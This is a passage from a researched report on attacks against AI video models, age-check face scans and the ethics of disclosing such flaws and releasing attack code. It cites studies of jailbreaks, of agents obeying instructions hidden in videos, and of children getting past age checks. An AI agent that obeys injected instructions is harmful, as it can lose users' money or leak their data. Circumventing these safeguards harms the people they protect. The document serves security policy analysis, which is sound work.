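Those figures may overstate the protection. Each of the final tests contained only one inserted instruction, always a harmless request to print random text. *Erase the Injected Region* (2026), a newer study of defences that adopts the same setting, also uses attacks not adapted to any particular defence. An attacker who studied a defence might do better. The activation method also requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't add it.

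In tests of eight open models, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that video inputs also made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests (*Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video*).

The risk from an agent that obeys instructions in a video depends more on what the agent is allowed to do than on how likely it is to obey. An agent with access to a user's email and bank account could lose the user's money before the user learns that the video contained an instruction, while an agent that can only answer questions will give a strange answer. The financial loss is an inference, because the *ARGUS* tests measured only the models' answers.

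### Age and identity checks by video selfie

Some websites ask users to record their face so that software can estimate their age. A child who passes can use services meant for older people. Such checks have spread quickly, and Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) describes their deployment in the UK as unprecedented in scale.

Some children get past age checks. Euronews (2026) reports on a survey of 1,270 UK children aged 9 to 16 and their parents by the online-safety organisation Internet Matters. Of the children, 46% thought the checks were easy to bypass and 17% thought they were difficult. In one case, a platform's face scan estimated a 12-year-old boy's age as 15, which would get him past a minimum age of 13 but not one of 16 or 18.

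About 32% of respondents to the survey had bypassed an age check, but fooling a face scan was less common than other methods, according to Sims in *Kids are using fake mustaches, VPNs, and their parents' accounts*. The AVP Association, the trade body for age-check providers, points out in its *Response to Internet Matters report* that the most common method was giving a false date of birth, reported by 13% of the children. The association has an interest in defending the technology, but it is right to distinguish this method from fooling a face scan, because a typed birthday involves no video analysis. Sims also reports that software for defeating Discord's face scans appeared after the service introduced age checks.

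Australia's experience supports the same reading. Its rules barring under-16s from major social media platforms took effect in December 2025. *Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that testers opened 50 accounts with a declared age of 16, and that nine of ten platforms never asked for proof. The regulator, eSafety, surveyed more than 4,000 children three months after the rules began. Just over half of those who kept an account said the platform had not asked them to prove their age, according to Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids*.

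Some platforms that used face scans let children try again until they got the result they wanted. The regulator also noted that these scans make more errors near the age limit, according to Biometric Update's *Social media giants not properly following Australia age check rules, says eSafety*. If a 15-year-old had a 20% chance of passing each attempt and the attempts were independent, the chance of passing at least once in five would be $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. Repeated scans of one face probably produce similar errors, so the real increase would be smaller, but limiting attempts would still be an easy improvement.

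Laboratory tests suggest that deliberate changes in appearance can also fool the models. Three researchers in Greece tested seven age-estimation models on photographs with four kinds of simulated change. After the most damaging change, the models misclassified an average of 20.8% of the people they had correctly judged under age, according to Biometric Update's *Basic visual manipulations can fool some FAE, but there's a solution*. Training a small additional classifier improved the results. The researchers did not test complete systems, which may combine the face estimate with other evidence.

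Unlike an age estimate, an identity check tests whether a face matches a particular person's document or earlier photograph. An impostor who passes could take over an account or open one in someone else's name. The failure rates for age estimates can't be used to predict how often impostors would pass, because a model that misjudges age may still be good at telling people apart.

### Which uses carry the greatest risk?

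The table ranks these uses by the harm one successful attack could cause, considering whether anyone could undo the harm and what else might catch the error. The ranking is a judgment because the studies measured wrong outputs far more often than their consequences.

| Rank | Use | Possible harm | Can it be undone? | Possible second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vehicles, drones and robots | Injury or death | No | Other sensors and independent safety controls |
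| 2 | Software agents | Stolen money or leaked data | Often not | The user's approval before an action |
| 3 | Surveillance alerts | A missed crime or emergency | Rarely, though recordings may help later | Guards and other alarms |
| 4 | Age and identity checks | A stolen account, or a child exposed to harmful material | The account can be recovered, but the exposure remains | Documents and account behaviour |
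| 5 | Summaries | A misled reader | Usually, if a correction arrives in time | The original video |
| 6 | Search and recommendation | The wrong audience or lost views | Mostly, by correcting the labels | Titles and viewers' behaviour |

Age checks would rank first by evidence of real-world evasion, because children are already getting past them, while the vehicle and agent results come from researchers' tests. The second check can also change a product's rank. An agent that must ask before every payment is much less dangerous than one that can spend freely, provided the user sees the actual payment details and not just the agent's description of them.

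## Does disclosure as practised in software security fit attacks on learned models?

A researcher who finds a way to hide a violent clip from a moderation model has to decide whom to tell and when to publish. The standard practice in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the affected company first and publishes after an agreed period. Most of this procedure also works for learned models, whose behaviour comes from training data and not from rules that a programmer wrote. The waiting period fits less well, because it is meant to give the company time to fix the flaw, and some flaws in learned models have no known fix.

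### From private report to public notice

CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* comes from a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled software disclosures since 1988. CERT/CC divides the process into six steps:

1. A researcher discovers a flaw.
2. The researcher reports it privately to the vendor, the company responsible for the product, or to a coordinator if necessary.
3. The vendor confirms that the report is accurate and decides how urgent it is.
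4. The vendor develops and tests a remedy, ideally a software patch.
5. The public learns of the flaw and the remedy.
6. Users apply the remedy to their own systems.

The public notice usually carries an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, so that everyone can refer to the flaw by the same number. A flaw without a number is easy to overlook. Security scanners tend to identify the software on a machine and look up its CVE numbers, according to *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020). US agencies under orders to patch all known vulnerabilities usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which requires a CVE number for every entry.

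Reports don't always reach the right person. In May 2026, a reporter asked the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about keys to its cloud systems that were in a public code repository. The researcher who found them had already sent nine unanswered emails, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). Two months later, CISA and four allied agencies advised vendors to acknowledge reports, ideally within two or three business days, and to keep them separate from customer support.

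Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between two older positions. Many companies wanted researchers to keep flaws secret, because publication would help attackers. Supporters of full disclosure wanted all the details published immediately, so that users could protect themselves and companies could no longer ignore the problem. Under the compromise, the company gets time to fix the flaw before the details are made public. In *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper from November 2021, Dempsey and Grotto recall that disclosure programmes were controversial at first among organisations that feared what researchers might find. Such programmes are now widespread, and US federal agencies must have them.

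### What a deadline does to a vendor's incentives

A company that expects a flaw to stay secret has little reason to hurry. A publication date changes that, and a simple model shows when. Suppose a complete fix costs $C$, and an attack would cost the company $L$, including the damage to its reputation. Let $p_0$ be the chance of an attack while the flaw is secret and $p_1$ the higher chance after publication. The fix saves the company $p_0L$ on average if the flaw would otherwise stay secret, and $p_1L$ if the researcher is going to publish. The deadline therefore changes the company's decision when

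$$p_0L < C < p_1L.$$

In a hypothetical case, a fix costs 1 million dollars, an attack would cost 10 million, and the chance of an attack is 5% before publication and 30% after it. Without a publication deadline, the fix saves an average of 500,000 dollars, so the company puts it off. A deadline raises the average saving to 3 million, so the company pays for the fix.

Now suppose the best available fix stops only a quarter of attacks. Even with a deadline, it saves 750,000 dollars, less than it costs. The company does nothing, and publication raises its expected loss from 500,000 dollars to 3 million. The deadline could still help, for example by prompting the company to add human review or by warning customers not to rely on the product. But the usual argument for a deadline is that it gets flaws fixed, and that depends on a fix effective enough to justify its cost.

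### A flaw with no patch

Most software flaws are programming mistakes that a programmer can often correct by changing a few lines of code, but a learned model has no such lines. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the winning entry in a competition to make image classifiers resist subtle noise patterns. The classifier's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and it needed additional training on over a billion images, yet the attacks still worked more than half the time.

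Retraining can also cost more than a company thinks fixing a flaw is worth. When OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3, one of its early language models, it decided the bug was not serious enough to justify correcting the data and retraining the model, which would have cost an estimated 4.6 million dollars. Lohn and Hoffman add that a defence against one attack can make another easier. A model that gets better at spotting hidden tanks might also be easier to trick into seeing tanks that aren't there.

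Defences for video have also recovered few of the clips that models missed, although the defences Zhu and colleagues tested did not involve retraining.

### A success rate in place of a yes or no

A vendor can usually confirm an ordinary software flaw by running the researcher's example on the affected version. An attack on a learned model may work only some of the time. If it succeeds on 10% of independent attempts, five attempts will all fail 59% of the time ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$), and a vendor who stopped there would reject a genuine report.

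Confirming a fix takes even more work. A vendor would need about 300 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the attack's true success rate is below 1%. That conclusion would cover only the videos and settings tested, and it might no longer hold after the vendor next updated the model. If a fix lowered the success rate from 80% to 40%, the vendor and the researcher might reasonably disagree about whether to call the flaw fixed.

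They might also disagree about whether it was a flaw at all. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, give the example of a person whose sunglasses make them harder for a face-recognition system to identify. Wearing sunglasses is hardly an attack, but it has the same effect on the system. Every video model also makes mistakes on unaltered videos, so a report of one missed clip establishes little without the model's usual error rate. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a process for ruling on such disputes.

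### Many vendors and copies that nobody can recall

A transfer attack can affect several companies at once, as O-Attack did. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, similarly concludes that companies need to coordinate on jailbreaks that work on every harmful request in a test, rather than treat them as bugs in one company's product.

Telling more companies makes it harder to keep the flaw secret until everyone is ready. If ten companies each had an independent 5% chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%. The researcher may not know whom to tell, because companies often don't reveal which public model their product contains. Dempsey and Grotto recommend that software suppliers include any pre-trained models in the component lists they give customers. But they acknowledge that more openness about how an AI system works can also help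 attackers, for instance in choosing a surrogate.

The maker of an open model can release a better version but can't withdraw the old one, because anyone who has downloaded the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) can keep using them. Lohn and Hoffman compare systems that vendors can't or won't repair to old software that vendors no longer support. In 2017, the WannaCry attack hit Britain's National Health Service especially hard because the service still used Windows XP computers, for which no patch was available.

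Fine-tuned models are harder still to track. With ordinary software, a security team can use the version number to find which machines need a patch, and the patch's digital fingerprint to check that nobody has tampered with it. If every customer has fine-tuned its own copy of a model, no common version number or patch covers them all. Each customer would have to test its own copy, then repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected model. Fine-tuning alone may not remove the flaw, as Lu, Yu and colleagues showed by attacking a fine-tuned system.

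### Model maker or platform?

The maker of a video language model controls the encoder, the token compression and the training. The platform that uses the model may choose how many frames to submit, and decides what other checks to run and what happens after the model answers "no". Suppose a short violent clip gets through because the model processed only one frame per second. The maker could raise the default rate or the platform could request more frames, so each could reasonably expect the other to act.

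When a flaw leaves no secure way to use a shared protocol (a standard way for devices to communicate), the CVE programme assigns one number to the protocol instead of one to every product that uses it. According to Spring and colleagues, this makes clear that the protocol's designer is responsible for the fix. The rule doesn't settle the video case, because a different frame rate might make the same model safe enough for one platform and too expensive for another.

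### What three policy papers would keep and change

Dempsey and Grotto argue that existing disclosure practice already covers attacks on learned models. Computer security protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and an attack that makes a system return false results damages its integrity. They therefore recommend keeping existing policies but naming AI in them, since many organisations might otherwise assume it is excluded.

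Dempsey and Grotto identify the waiting period as the main difference. A vendor may be unable to repair a model "no matter how long the researcher holds off publication". Vendors would then have to concentrate on limiting the damage, and should more often withdraw the model or not deploy it at all. They also ask whether companies should assume that every learned model is vulnerable, even without a specific report. That would be prudent, but a platform would still need reports to learn whether a corner insert defeats its model 5% or 95% of the time.

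Lohn and Hoffman argue that if vendors often can't remove a flaw, disclosure should also inform the people who use the system, because they can switch off a feature, add an independent check or accept the risk knowingly. By contrast, Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, doesn't disclose flaws it discovers in software that is "vulnerable by design", because it sees no security benefit in fixing just one of them. Lohn and Hoffman warn that applying the same reasoning to learned models could leave many users unaware of the danger.

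For video, the advice to inform users suits a platform that rents a model, since the platform can add checks. It is less helpful to someone reading an automatic summary, because their only real protection is to watch the video.

Lohn and Hoffman also want disclosures to include working examples of attacks more often, so that organisations can test their own versions of a model. They consider this less risky than in ordinary software because attacks on learned models tend to be unreliable outside the laboratory. That premise looks weaker now than in 2022, because O-Attack has succeeded against closed models and ordinary edits have succeeded against open video models. One of their examples, a pattern painted on a missile launcher, is probably still unreliable, though.

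Musser and colleagues report on a workshop that CSET and Stanford held in July 2022 with people from industry, government, universities and the law. The participants agreed that AI flaws differ from ordinary software flaws but did not think this justified a separate process. They considered CVE numbers, severity scores and coordinated disclosure broad enough for many types of AI flaw, provided security teams worked with people who understood machine learning. They also expected companies to leave systems with known flaws online more often and to rely on reducing the harm.

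The participants were more cautious about publicity. They widely supported telling people when an AI model affects a sensitive decision about them, such as one on housing or credit, but many objected to publishing every flaw. They wanted companies to have a protected way to share information about attacks, but found that no specialised, trusted forum for this existed.

The papers' recommendations are compatible, though their agreement counts for less because Dempsey, Lohn and Spring also helped organise the workshop. Private reporting and confirmation can stay much as they are, but when no patch is coming, users have to rely more on the notice they are given.

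### The case that software already copes with this

Software has design flaws too, and some took years to deal with. Spring and colleagues cite weaknesses in DES, an encryption method that researchers broke in the early 1990s, and in MD5, a method for fingerprinting files. By 2008, researchers could in practice produce two different files with the same MD5 fingerprint. Every product that relied on either method inherited its weakness, and the MD5 weakness has a CVE number. Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, are a closer parallel to learned models. Lohn and Hoffman note that the fixes came slowly and reduced computers' performance.

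Disclosure accommodates such cases by separating a fix, which removes the flaw, from a mitigation, which only makes it harder to exploit or less harmful. To mitigate a flaw, a company might filter suspicious inputs or isolate the vulnerable system from the rest of its network. CERT/CC has already applied this approach to learned models. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites a CERT/CC notice warning that classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual method, can be attacked so that they return the wrong category. The notice covers a whole class of systems rather than one vendor's product.

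The comparison with MD5 fails in one respect. Developers could replace MD5 with stronger methods that did the same job, but no visual encoder is known to match today's encoders without being vulnerable to perturbations. After a general warning, companies can therefore only adopt mitigations or limit what they use the model for.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) are more optimistic. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, they argue that AI companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that the real obstacle is the lack of a safe and reliable way to report one. This is plausible for a particular jailbreak, which a company can learn to recognise and block, but less convincing for a whole family of attacks, since they also note that researchers consistently find new ways around the safeguards.

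The attacks on video vary in the same way:

| Flaw | Available remedy | Who could apply it |
|---|---|---|
| The service always samples frames at the same positions | Random positions | The service |
| The service ignores transparency that viewers' players apply | Conversion to a format without transparency | The service or the platform |
| The model never receives a short clip | More frames, at a higher cost | The model's maker or the platform |
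| The model receives harmful content but fails to report it | Less compression or new training, with uncertain results | Mainly the model's maker |
| A perturbation transfers between models | Partial defences only | Several model makers at once |

The flaws in the first two rows are close to ordinary software bugs. A company could correct them without changing the model, and a researcher could reasonably wait for the fix. For the last two rows, a waiting period mostly gives the company time to add other checks. A general claim that coordinated disclosure does or doesn't fit "AI flaws" is therefore likely to be wrong about some of them.

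### Official handling of AI flaws in 2026

Much of the official work in 2026 has dealt with the rapidly growing number of flaws that AI tools help people find in ordinary software, rather than with attacks on learned models. By mid-April, the CVE programme had received 18,247 reports for the year, 27.9% more than in the same period of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026) record that more than 700 people from 70 countries registered for a forum on AI in July. It covered the use of AI to discover vulnerabilities, not vulnerabilities in AI models.

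Flaws in learned models can get CVE numbers. Dempsey and Grotto list several already assigned to products with machine-learning components, including an email filter from the security company Proofpoint. Under the rules in force in 2020, the CVE programme had to accept as a vulnerability any issue that the product's owner considered one. The main obstacle was therefore likely to be that owners might be unwilling to call a model's error a vulnerability. Dempsey and Grotto were unsure whether the programme's severity scores could be adapted to such flaws, but they saw no reason to delay disclosure until that was settled.

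AI companies may soon have more influence over CVE numbering. In April, Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA, which funds the CVE programme, said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic "should be better represented" in it. One way to take part is to become a numbering authority, which can assign CVE numbers itself. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that the programme had 502 of these authorities at the end of March and more than 530 by August. The CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0* also list service providers, researchers and national response teams as possible authorities, so others besides model makers could number a flaw.

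In July, CISA, the US National Security Agency and the Japanese, Dutch and British national coordination centres updated their general advice on vulnerability disclosure (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*). The guidance is for software manufacturers and online service providers, a description that fits a commercial video-labelling service. According to Help Net Security, the Cyber Resilience Act extends the duty to publish a disclosure policy to suppliers that operate in the EU.

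Britain has come closer to adapting the process for AI. In *From bugs to bypasses*, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre consider how disclosure could work for the safeguards that stop generative AI systems from doing harmful things. They have suggested principles for programmes that accept or pay for reports of ways around those safeguards. According to Professional Security, they also advise organisations to have sound security processes first, because organisations without them might mishandle the reports. A programme written for chatbots could exclude a report that a moderation model missed a violent clip, because the model hasn't broken any rule about what it may say. The company would have to state that missed content is in scope.

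Official deadlines are still set for flaws that already have a patch. A directive CISA issued in June requires federal civilian agencies to patch the highest-risk flaws in as little as three days, according to ABA Banking Journal's *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities* (2026). CISA's initial analysis of one agency found that only 1% of its flaws were in that category and that most patches could wait for the next system upgrade. Three days may be enough to install a patch that a vendor has already written, but it would rarely be enough to retrain a large model, test it for new weaknesses and check how many harmless videos it now blocks.

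## Does publishing attack code help defenders more than attackers?

A researcher with a working attack on a video model has to decide whether to publish the finding, how fully to describe the method, and whether to release the code. People learn from the finding that a product fails and roughly how often. A full description lets a skilled reader rebuild the attack, and the code lets people run it who couldn't build it themselves. Arguments about publication often treat these as one decision. But a platform can add human review after reading the finding alone, so a good reason to publish the finding may not justify releasing the code.

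### Why researchers release code

Written descriptions leave out details that change results. One example comes from a dispute over Glaze, a tool that adds perturbations to artwork to stop AI models from copying an artist's style. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) described a way to remove the protection. Glaze's developers at the University of Chicago first tested their own version of the attack. When the researchers shared the original code, the developers found that it produced better images, which meant their first tests had underestimated the attack.

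Glaze's developers also shared code with Hönig and colleagues, who had found Glaze less effective than its developers claimed even before trying to defeat it. With one of the developers' own scripts, the two teams traced the discrepancy to small differences in how they had trained the copying model. Both exchanges were private, so they show that the people defending a system may need the code, but not that everyone should have it.

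Researchers also need attack code to test new defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences accepted at leading machine-learning conferences and got past all of them. Before submitting their paper, they contacted the team behind each defence and offered to share code or altered examples for checking. One team did not reply, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues then released the code for every attack so that others could reproduce the results and re-test the defences.

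That position, notifying the authors first and then publishing everything, was easy to take for research proposals with few or no users. In *Why I attack* (2024), Carlini, who worked on both papers, recalls that hardly anyone was using machine-learning models when he began attacking them in 2018, so he saw little benefit in delaying publication. A commercial moderation service, by contrast, has both users and people trying to get past it.

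Released code may be less useful for testing than its supporters hope. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences and that each attack needed careful tuning. A company that tests a new defence with code written for an old one may wrongly conclude that the new defence works. The need for tuning also limits unskilled attackers, at least against a service that has a defence.

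Two other arguments for release are that public code makes a flaw hard for a vendor to dismiss as theoretical, and that attackers may already know about the flaw. Carlini's team found a way to extract part of a commercial language model through its public interface. Another group independently discovered the same attack and published it a week later. If two research groups could find it at about the same time, a criminal might have found it too.

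### Why others hold it back

The main objection to releasing attack code is that it lowers the skill an attacker needs. Someone who could not compute a perturbation might be able to run a finished program on a hundred videos. The risk is greater if the flaw has no fix, or if the program runs a transfer attack such as O-Attack, which works against several companies' models.

Releasing code publicly is also irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies strangers have made. Researchers can give code to the affected companies privately, so the case for releasing it publicly depends on what everyone else would do with it.

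### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to weigh these effects. Publication helps attackers only if they would not have obtained the knowledge anyway and can use it. The same conditions apply to defenders, but the benefit to them also depends on how many people will start working on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can spread to everyone who needs it.

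Publishing attack research most helps people who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and its position depends on what the researcher releases. A new insight mainly helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves, while code helps less skilled people, since an expert could rebuild it from the paper. AI coding assistants have probably made it easier since 2020 for less skilled people to turn a written method into a program. If so, withholding code delays attackers less than it used to, and the amount of detail in the written description matters more.

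Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common excuse for publishing, that another research group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasoned this way, none would hold anything back. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. The chance that attackers will discover the method themselves is still relevant to that decision.

A simple calculation shows how the factors interact. Suppose $a_0$ people are able and willing to carry out an attack before publication, and each attempt succeeds with probability $s_0$. Publication raises the number of people to $a_1$ but leads to defences that lower the success rate to $s_1$. If each person makes the same number of attempts as before, publication reduces the number of successful attacks only when

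$$a_1 s_1 < a_0 s_0, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{a_1}{a_0} < \frac{s_0}{s_1}.$$

Once everyone has installed a software patch that stops the attack completely, $s_1$ is zero and the number of people with the code no longer matters. But the best defence that Cao and colleagues tried against their attack on prompt-guided sampling only lowered its average success rate from 93.2% to 77.5%. Even if publication led every platform to adopt that defence, successful attacks would still increase if the number of attackers grew by more than about 20%.

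Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused will worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits. For example, no company can patch people's tendency to trust a familiar voice, which criminals exploited when they used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the phone.

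This reason applies only partly to video moderation. The weakness is in a technical system, which its operator can change centrally without asking millions of people to behave differently. A good solution would therefore spread easily, but for some of the attacks nobody has one. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework also covers only security. It leaves out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories, so a researcher could accept their analysis and still decide to publish.

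### GPT-2's staged release

Shevlane and Dafoe developed the framework in response to a dispute about OpenAI's language model GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but withheld the trained weights of its larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It planned to release the model in stages and called the policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

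Critics answered with arguments from software security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that partial publication was futile because a malicious group could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the delay of around a month common for software flaws. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that people could study the threat and prepare for it. They immediately published the code for building it. They gave the weights of the larger versions to people who asked by email, then made them public several months later.

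Shevlane and Dafoe objected that these arguments assumed a fix would follow publication, as it usually does with software. The students' replication showed only that capable people did not need OpenAI's weights. Less capable people, who were the most likely to benefit from a finished model, might still have needed them.

### When exploit code for software became public

Security firms have measured what happens after the release of exploit code, the software equivalent of attack code. The largest of these studies, *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021), by the Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security, used data on 13 million computers and other assets at nearly 500 organisations. It found that when exploit code appeared before a patch, attackers began exploiting the flaw an average of 98 days earlier. A separate study by the two firms the year before had put the attackers' advantage at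 47 days, according to Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?*. That study concentrated on flaws known to have been used in attacks, which Duo reports made up 473 of the more than 17,000 listed in 2019.

The 2021 study also tested whether releasing exploits early helped defenders, and SC Magazine's *Publishing exploits early doesn’t encourage patching or help defense, data shows* reports the results. A detection signature is a pattern that security software uses to recognise an attack.

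| Measure (medians) | Exploit code before the patch | Exploit code after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Systems patched within 3 months | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Systems patched within 6 months | 57.5% | 59.3% |
| Systems patched within 12 months | 67.8% | 70.6% |
| Time to a detection signature | 27 days | 4 days |

Early release evidently did not make organisations install patches faster. But this only partly tests the argument about pressure, because it measures how quickly organisations installed patches, not how quickly vendors wrote them.

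Attackers also exploited flaws with public exploit code nearly 15 times as much as flaws without it. This is weaker evidence that the code caused the attacks, because people tend to write exploits for flaws that are serious, easy to exploit and present on many machines, which attackers would favour anyway.

A before-and-after comparison reduces that problem. The first report in Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction* series found that detected exploitation rose fivefold when exploit code came out. But half of all exploits appeared within two weeks of the flaw's publication, so some of the increase may have come from the announcement of the flaw rather than the release of the code.

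Attacks are also hard to measure. The 2020 study's press release (TMCnet, 2020) acknowledged that released code might increase the number of attacks detected rather than the number that occur, because it helps security companies write signatures. The later figures weaken this explanation for flaws whose code came out before the patch, since their signatures took longer. Better detection could still exaggerate the difference between flaws with and without public code, because attacks on a flaw with no signature may go unseen.

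Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reports that about two-thirds of the exploitations observed in the 2021 study had no known public code behind them. Many of these, such as typing database commands into a website's form, require no code. But only 6.5% of flaws had public code. If those flaws accounted for a third of all exploitation, each would on average have been exploited about seven times as often as a flaw without code. The study's own figure is 15 times, presumably because it counts exploitation differently.

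Together, the studies are fairly good evidence against releasing exploit code before a patch exists, but they provide much less evidence about releasing it afterwards. The 2021 study mostly compared early and late release, and the patching rates show no sign that late release did harm.

### Would attacks on learned models follow the same pattern?

The software evidence supports waiting to publish attack code until a patch is available. When nobody knows how to fix a flaw in a learned model, that rule would mean withholding the code indefinitely, a policy the studies did not test.

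When a fix exists, a video service may be able to apply it much faster than organisations patch their software, because the operator of a hosted model can update it once for everyone. Software patches protect only the customers who install them. Organisations took about 22 days to fix half of the flaws in their Google and Microsoft products, and more than 900 days to fix half of those in SAP and Linux. Attackers might therefore have only a short time to use newly released code against a hosted model, although people running their own copies of an open model would remain exposed.

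Attackers also have different motives. Criminals can use exploit code to take control of a company's computers, which they can profit from in many ways. Getting a video past moderation mostly earns that video viewers, and ordinary editing may be enough to do it. Released code for video attacks might therefore attract fewer users than software exploits do, but this is a guess. Security companies can count software attacks using sensors on millions of machines, but there is no comparable public count of altered videos. A platform could start by searching its stored uploads for traces of a published attack and comparing the months before and after the code's release.

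### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple announced a system to find known child sexual abuse material in photos that users uploaded to iCloud. The user's device would compute a fingerprint of each photo with a neural network called NeuralHash and compare it with a database of prohibited images. After more than 30 matches, Apple staff would review the photos.

On 18 August, someone using the name AsuharietYgvar published a reconstruction of NeuralHash, which was already in the iPhone's software. The aim was to help other researchers understand the algorithm before Apple launched the system, according to a TechCrunch passage that phaZed posted on a forum for computer technicians. Hours later, another person produced two clearly different images with the same fingerprint, according to Vice's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions*.

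Apple replied that it had never relied on keeping NeuralHash secret, that the published version was not the final one, and that a second, private fingerprint on its servers would catch deliberate false matches. Experts disagreed about how serious the collision was. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told Vice that it was a valid proof of concept and that he expected the final version to have collisions too. Nicholas Weaver of the International Computer Science Institute thought an attacker could do little more than annoy Apple's reviewers. Both could be right, since Green was talking about the fingerprint and Weaver about the whole system.

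The Educated Guesswork blog post *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* argued that the release changed little, because anyone familiar with such fingerprints could have predicted the attacks. It distinguished forgery, in which a harmless image matches the database, from evasion, in which an altered prohibited image no longer does. Apple's second fingerprint and human reviewers guarded against forgery. The only obvious protection against evasion was to keep NeuralHash secret, which would have conflicted with Apple's promise that outsiders could verify the system. Evasion was already simple, because a user could turn off photo uploads to iCloud.

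Outsiders learned useful things from the published model. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), a collection of reactions, quotes Brad Dwyer, who searched a public image collection and found two pairs of different, unaltered pictures with matching fingerprints. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues later altered 10,000 ordinary images and made about 90% of them match an entry in a stand-in database. They had extracted the network from a Mac, so people with enough skill could have done without the published reconstruction.

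Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria favoured releasing the code in this case. Many people already owned a device containing the model, and Apple had not yet started scanning, so the code did not weaken any safeguard in use. It is less clear whether the code put useful pressure on Apple. Apple later withdrew the plan, but it was already facing heavy criticism over privacy. The code can't have prompted Apple's second fingerprint either, because Apple had described it the week before the code was released.

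Secrecy would not have hidden every weakness. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel treated NeuralHash as a black box and used only pictures of faces. They found different images with the same fingerprint after about $2^{16}$, or 65,536, computations. A well-designed 96-bit fingerprint should require about $2^{48}$, roughly four billion times as many. These were chance matches between two faces, which are easier to find than a match for a particular database entry. The test still exposed a serious flaw without any published code. The model remains on Apple's devices for a purpose the company has not disclosed.

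### The dispute over Glaze

Glaze reverses the usual roles. The perturbation is the defence, which an artist adds to a picture before posting it, and the attack removes it. Hönig and colleagues asked people to compare imitations made from protected art with those made from unprotected art. With the best single attack, people preferred the imitation made from protected art more than 40% of the time for the median artist, where 50% would mean the protection had no effect.

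The researchers told the makers of the protection tools before publishing, and Glaze released a new version designed to resist the attack. The researchers published without waiting to see whether that version worked. Carlini explains why in *Why I attack*, his reply to criticism from Ben Zhao, the professor whose group created Glaze.

Carlini places flaws on a spectrum from patchable to unpatchable. A website's owner can correct a programming error for every user at once, so Carlini gives owners time to do so before he publishes. He waited 90 days before publishing a way to extract training data from ChatGPT. He considers Glaze unpatchable because artists lose control of a picture when they publish it. Someone could download Glaze-protected pictures today, wait for an attack to appear, and then use it on all of them. Each day of delay in publishing an attack would lead more artists to post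 work under a protection that had already failed.

Glaze's developers thanked the researchers for their rigorous testing and advance notice, but disagreed with what they took to be the paper's conclusion, that imperfect protection is worse than none. They compared Glaze to spam filters and antivirus software, which are useful even though people keep finding ways around them. They also said that artists understand the risk and will protect their images again when a better version comes out. Hönig and colleagues had already objected that the older copies may survive in an internet archive.

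Much of the disagreement depends on what artists would do without Glaze. A weak protection harms artists who would otherwise keep their work offline if they post it because they wrongly believe it is safe, but artists who would post anyway lose little besides some picture quality. Neither side offers data on how many artists are in each group.

Carlini's reasoning strongly supports publishing the finding quickly, since artists needed to know that the tool could fail. It supports releasing code less strongly, because artists can act on the warning without the code. The distinction made little practical difference in this case because the attack combined standard tools that predated the protections, so a short description was nearly as useful to a forger as the code.

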